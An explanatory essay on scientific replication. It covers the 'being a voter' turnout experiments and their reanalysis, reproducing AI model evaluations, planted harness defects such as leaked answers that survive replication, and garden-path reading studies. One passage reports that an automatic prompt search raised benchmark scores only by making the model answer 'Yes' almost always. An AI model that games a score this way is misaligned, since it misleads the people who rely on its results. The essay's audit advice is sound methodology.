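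When a replication fails, there is usually no obvious reason, and defenders of the original effect propose a moderator, a condition that strengthens, weakens or removes the effect. The proposal becomes credible if they name the condition before the next experiment and the effect returns when that experiment restores the original condition. Naming it in advance matters because someone who independently tests 20 irrelevant differences between the studies at the 5% level has a 64% chance of finding at least one that seems to matter.

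### Does the word "voter" make people vote?

In 2011, Bryan and others reported that people were more likely to vote if a survey just before an election asked them about "being a voter" instead of "voting". They argued that the noun presents voting as a chance to claim an identity that people value. The figures in the table come from *Voting behavior is unaffected by subtle linguistic cues* (Gerber, Huber and Fang, 2020), which reports the last of three large experiments that Gerber and Huber ran with different co-authors.

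| Published | Election | People | Turnout with "voting" | Effect of "being a voter" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 2008 presidential, California | 88 | 82% | +14 points |
| 2011 | 2009 governor, New Jersey | 214 | 79% | +11 points |
| 2016 | 2014 primaries, three states | 4,468 | 31% | Not significant |
| 2018 | 2015 governors and one mayor | 3,078 | 44% | Not significant |
| 2020 | 2016 presidential, seven states | 1,678 | 79% | Not significant |

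After the first failure, the original team objected that the primaries were the wrong setting. Nearly half were uncontested, and the team argued that few people care about being a voter in an election that nobody is discussing. When the team asked people to imagine both a primary like these and a close race for governor, people attached much more value to being a voter in the race for governor. The team was right to propose this moderator, because it followed from the theory and gave the next experiment a specific condition to change.

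The 2018 experiment took place in more prominent elections, and the published analysis again showed no effect. Bryan and his new co-authors reanalysed the data and disagreed. The experiment had surveyed people from three days before the election until the polls closed, so some had probably already voted. The original experiments had surveyed people only on the day before and before 9 a.m. on election day. The published analysis also included 120 control variables, 25 of which the software had to drop because they overlapped too much with others. When Bryan and colleagues used only people surveyed the day before, with no controls, they found that the noun raised turnout by 5.8 percentage points (p = .036, one-tailed).

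They then ran a specification curve, a multiverse analysis with a significance test for the whole set of results. It covered 1,200 analyses, including some that used the replicators' choices. The median effect was 2.9 points, and 42% of the analyses were significant. To find out how often chance would produce this, they shuffled the two wordings among the participants 10,000 times and reran all the analyses each time. The median effect was at least as large in 2.4% of the shuffled datasets. When they used only data from the two days before the election, the median effect was 4.2 points and 216 of 218 analyses were significant. The other two used the replicators' full set of controls.

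Replicators therefore have as much freedom in their analyses as original researchers, and perhaps a motive to use it, since overturning a famous finding attracts attention. Preregistration doesn't fully solve the problem, because a plan can include choices that make a significant result unlikely, such as too many overlapping controls. Bryan and colleagues suggest that replicators consult the original researchers about the plan and include any disputed choices in a specification curve.

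However, the reanalysis is weaker evidence that the noun works than its 1,200 analyses make it seem. They all use the same participants. The tests are one-tailed, and an ordinary two-tailed test of the 5.8-point effect gives p = .07. An algorithm found the two-day limit in the same data, so the 216 significant results do not independently confirm that limit.

A draft reply on a psychology blog, Replication Index's *Christopher J. Bryan claims replicators p-hack to get non-significant results* (2019), calls the day-before result "noteworthy, but hardly a smoking gun". It also takes the p-values of the three studies in the 2011 paper (.044, .018 and .027) as a sign that the original team had itself searched for significant results. This is only a hint, because by the post's own estimate the studies had about 60% power, and three such studies would all reach significance about 22% of the time.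 The draft also names the wrong experiment as the source of the reanalysed data, but its main recommendation of a precise, preregistered replication is sound.

The 2020 paper reports such a test, which Gerber and Huber ran during the 2016 presidential election to answer the objection about unimportant elections. They surveyed registered voters online the day before the election. Turnout was 75.9% with the noun, 78.5% with the verb and 77.8% among people who answered questions about shopping. Gerber and colleagues write that their confidence interval excludes the original effects. But the interval they print is one-sided, with no upper limit below 100 points, so it excludes no benefit, however large. Their standard error of 2.0 points does give an ordinary 95% interval of −6.5 to +1.3 points, which excludes both the original effects and the median effects in the reanalysis.

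The noun effect thus failed the test that its defenders had asked for, in an experiment that also satisfied the timing condition from the reanalysis. In the three most competitive states, the estimate was +0.8 points, with an interval of about −4.9 to +6.5, so a modest effect is still possible. Some participants may have voted early, and the experiment did not screen for native English speakers. Early voters and non-native speakers would dilute an effect, but even if a third of the sample could not respond to the wording, an 11-point effect would shrink only to about 7. The warning about replicators' choices is correct, but the original estimates were very probably far too high.

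### What is different about AI models?

Psychologists can usually recruit new people who resemble the original participants. But if a company changes or withdraws a commercial model, outsiders cannot restore the original conditions. If a later model does not show the effect, the original result may have been wrong or the two models may differ, and outsiders cannot run an experiment to find out which. Researchers can reduce this risk by repeating important tests while the model is available and by saying in advance which other models should show the effect. If the model has open weights, they can also keep a copy to test later.

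Even a close copy of an experiment can produce different answers. Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, ran the same small model with the same software and requests on two kinds of graphics processor, at temperature 0. About 58% of the answers differed in at least one token, but accuracy never changed by more than one percentage point, and all nine main conclusions they rechecked held. A replication should therefore aim to reproduce the conclusion, which may hold even if the wording of the answers changes.

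A model's name doesn't fully identify it either. The model's files contained a separate output layer, which converts the last activations into token probabilities. Earlier versions of a popular program for running models ignored this layer without warning and used a different one, so two laboratories could have downloaded the same files and tested different models.

Unreported settings can matter even more. Xu and Chen tested the model Intern-S1-mini with reasoning on and a 512-token limit, and with reasoning off and a 1,500-token limit. The second configuration scored 40 points higher on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, and 29 points lower on GSM8K, the grade-school mathematics problems. A replicator has to guess any settings a paper doesn't report, and a wrong guess can make the replication fail for reasons unrelated to the original claim.

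A small open-weight model may also be unable to do the task at all, just as hardly anyone answered the emails. Researchers should therefore first confirm that the model shows the behaviour, as Jacopin did by checking how often each model rhymed. They also need to know the smallest effect the test could detect.

Some boundary conditions are easier to test in AI models than in people. If someone claims that an effect appears only above a certain model size, researchers can run the same test on models of increasing size within days, whereas Gerber and Huber had to wait for a presidential election to run their test.

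### Defects that replicate

A successful direct replication makes it less likely that the original result was due to chance, but it repeats any fault in the original design, such as the placement of critical words at the end of sentences in the 2004 digging-in experiment.

Xu and Chen used an automatic search to improve the harness of an AI model tuned on the biology of ageing. The harness is everything around the model that affects its score, such as prompts, token limits and the program that reads the answers. The search found a retry rule that raised accuracy, and the gain replicated on new questions. Later audits found that the starting configuration produced no readable answers when re-evaluated on 556 questions. The software had also been sending the model the correct answer to each question, as if it were an earlier reply. Replication couldn't expose this leak because every request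 contained the answer.

They then planted known defects in a test system to find out whether replication would reproduce the false results. There were six defects:

- the leaked answers;
- errors in the answer key for questions about survival;
- a scoring rule that counted every unreadable reply as "A";
- an unrepresentative split of the questions;
- a starting token limit so low that the model usually ran out before it answered;
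- the wrong output layer.

They tested the first five defects on three models and the last on the one model it could affect, which made 16 pairs of defect and model. For each pair, they measured how far the defect moved the reported result from that of a clean system, first on about 2,000 questions and then on about 3,900 others. Under the preregistered rule, a distortion counted as reproduced if it was reliably larger than 5 points in both samples, went in the same direction in both, and had sizes that reliably differed by less than 5 points. Six pairs met this rule.

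| Planted defect | Model | Distortion in the first sample | Partly fixed by the design? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token limit too low at the start | Qwen3-1.7B-Longevity | +63.8 points | Yes |
| Token limit too low at the start | SmolLM3-3B | +16.4 points | Yes |
| Token limit too low at the start | Intern-S1-mini | +12.4 points | Yes |
| Unreadable replies count as "A" | SmolLM3-3B | +20.8 points | Yes |
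| Unreadable replies count as "A" | Intern-S1-mini | +28.9 points | Yes |
| Errors in the answer key | Qwen3-1.7B-Longevity | −14.5 points | No |

The token limit distorts the reported improvement over the starting configuration, while the factors in the other rows distort the accuracy itself.

Xu and Chen caution that five of the six results follow partly from the design. If 30% of a model's replies are unreadable and "A" is the right answer to 70% of those questions, counting unreadable replies as "A" adds 21 points, and it will add about the same in any large sample with a similar mix of questions. The low token limit likewise lowers the starting score by a similar amount each time. These five results illustrate why such defects replicate, but only weakly test whether they do. The answer-key result is more informative, and it recurred in a second study with a larger model, Qwen3-14B, where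 the distortion was −9.7 points in one sample and −9.0 in the other.

Across both studies, nine of the 20 pairs that could be evaluated met the rule, though the design partly determined the result for seven of those nine. Replication did not necessarily expose the defect in the other 11, because seven were inconclusive and a pair could also fail the rule if the defect had hardly changed the score. The leaked answers, which had gone unnoticed in the original project, did not meet the rule in any model. The experiment shows that some serious defects survive replication, but not how common such defects are.

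In the original project, the audits that found the leak involved reading the inputs, comparing the length of each request with its expected length, and comparing the scores with those of very simple strategies. Such checks also raise false alarms. In the first study, one check of the inputs flagged all seven clean systems, and one comparison with simple strategies flagged three of them.

An automatic prompt search raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on the ageing questions from 20% to about 54%, and gains of 30 points or more appeared in both samples. But always giving a fixed answer would also have scored 54%. On questions about whether someone survived ten years, the improved prompts led the model to answer "Yes" at least 94% of the time. The gain was real and replicated, but it is not evidence that the model had become better at judging who would survive.

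### A robust effect with a disputed cause

Replicating an effect may not settle its cause, even when the experiments have no flaws. The garden-path slowdown is among the best-established effects in psycholinguistics, but researchers still dispute why surprisal predicted so little of it in *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation* (Huang, Arehalli and colleagues, 2024), a self-paced reading study.

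Self-paced reading gives one time per word, which may combine several processes. In *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026) therefore showed 368 readers whole sentences and recorded their eye movements. This let them separate the time spent on a word before moving forward from the time spent rereading. They obtained 409 sets of surprisal estimates from language models of different designs, sizes and stages of training. For each set, they estimated how surprisal relates to reading in ordinary sentences, then used that relationship to predict the garden-path effects.

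The table gives the averages over three types of garden path, measured at the word after the one that resolves the ambiguity.

| Effect of the ambiguity | Readers | Closest prediction from surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| Extra time before moving forward | 16 ms | 12 ms |
| Increase in backward eye movements | 102% | 21% |
| Extra time when readers went back, including rereading | 584 ms | 29 ms |

Predictions based on surprisal came close to the human effect when readers moved forward, except in sentences like "The girl fed the lamb was upset". There, the forward delay at the word "was" averaged 33 ms, and the predicted delay was 11 ms. For rereading, every set of estimates fell far short of the human effect, and larger models did worse.

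Replacing the straight line between surprisal and time with a curve would not solve this, because a curve would still predict the same slowdown for equally surprising words in every kind of sentence. After words with a surprisal of 12 to 15 bits, readers who went back spent an average of 802 ms in ordinary sentences and 1,840 ms in ambiguous garden paths.

Timkey and colleagues conclude that surprisal accounts for routine reading but not for the extra effort of detecting or repairing a wrong analysis. Their method sorts trials by what the reader did next, which is a weakness because readers who moved forward may not have noticed the problem yet. More standard measures, which combine all the trials, gave broadly the same results but showed the contrast less clearly. Rereading is also a behaviour, so it is only indirect evidence of reanalysis.

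The opposing evidence comes from the adjusted GPT-2 models in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*. Before the extra training on human reading times, the smallest model predicted 7% to 19% of the slowdown at the word after the critical one, depending on the type of sentence. Afterwards, it predicted 73% to 83% on sentences left out of the training. It also predicted reading times in ordinary stories and articles better than before, so the benefit was not limited to garden-path sentences.

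The same kind of training was much less successful at reproducing a difficulty in relative clauses that most researchers attribute to memory. The best model captured only 22% of that effect, and its predictions for ordinary text sometimes became worse. This reduces the worry that the method can fit any pattern, though according to the paper, larger or more varied training data might overcome this limitation.

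These results came from self-paced reading, and the eye-tracking data are a harder test. In ordinary sentences, each bit of surprisal adds a similar number of milliseconds to forward reading and to the measure that includes rereading. If a model made the critical words surprising enough to predict an extra 584 ms of rereading, it should also predict hundreds of extra milliseconds of forward reading, but people show an extra 16 ms. The adjusted models could avoid this error only if their training had also changed how surprisal relates to the two measures in ordinary sentences. Researchers could check this by using those models to predict the eye movements.

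The two explanations may be compatible. Surprisal theory can describe how much work a word requires without saying how the brain does that work, and the brain could do it through reanalysis. *An Existence Proof* suggests two ways to make surprisal theory easier to refute. One is to restrict the models' training, for example to the amount of text a person encounters. The other is to claim that readers keep the competing analyses in mind at once. With that claim, the theory would conflict with reanalysis, since readers would not need to build an analysis they already had.

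### Matching results to explanations

Each pattern in the table calls for a different next step, and only the first calls mainly for more data.

| Pattern of results | Most reasonable reading | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The replication is not significant, and its interval includes both zero and useful effects | Inconclusive | Collect more independent observations |
| A precise replication excludes the original estimate but not a small effect | The original estimate was too large | Decide whether a small effect would matter |
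| The effect is absent, then returns when a new experiment restores a condition named beforehand | Real effect with a boundary condition | Vary the condition within one experiment |
| The effect stays absent after the named condition is restored, as with "being a voter" | The proposed condition does not rescue the effect | Stop relying on the original result |
| The result changes with defensible choices of analysis | The data do not settle the question | Agree on an analysis, then collect new data |
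| The model in the replication can't do the basic task | No test of the original claim | Use a model that can |
| The original model is gone and its successor does not show the effect | The claim about the original model remains unsettled | Test the general claim on models that researchers can keep |
| The effect recurs on new questions with the same software and scoring | Chance is unlikely, but a shared defect is possible | Read the inputs, try simple strategies and rebuild the test independently |
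| The effect recurs with different methods, as with garden paths | Robust effect, cause still open | Find a measure on which the rival explanations disagree |
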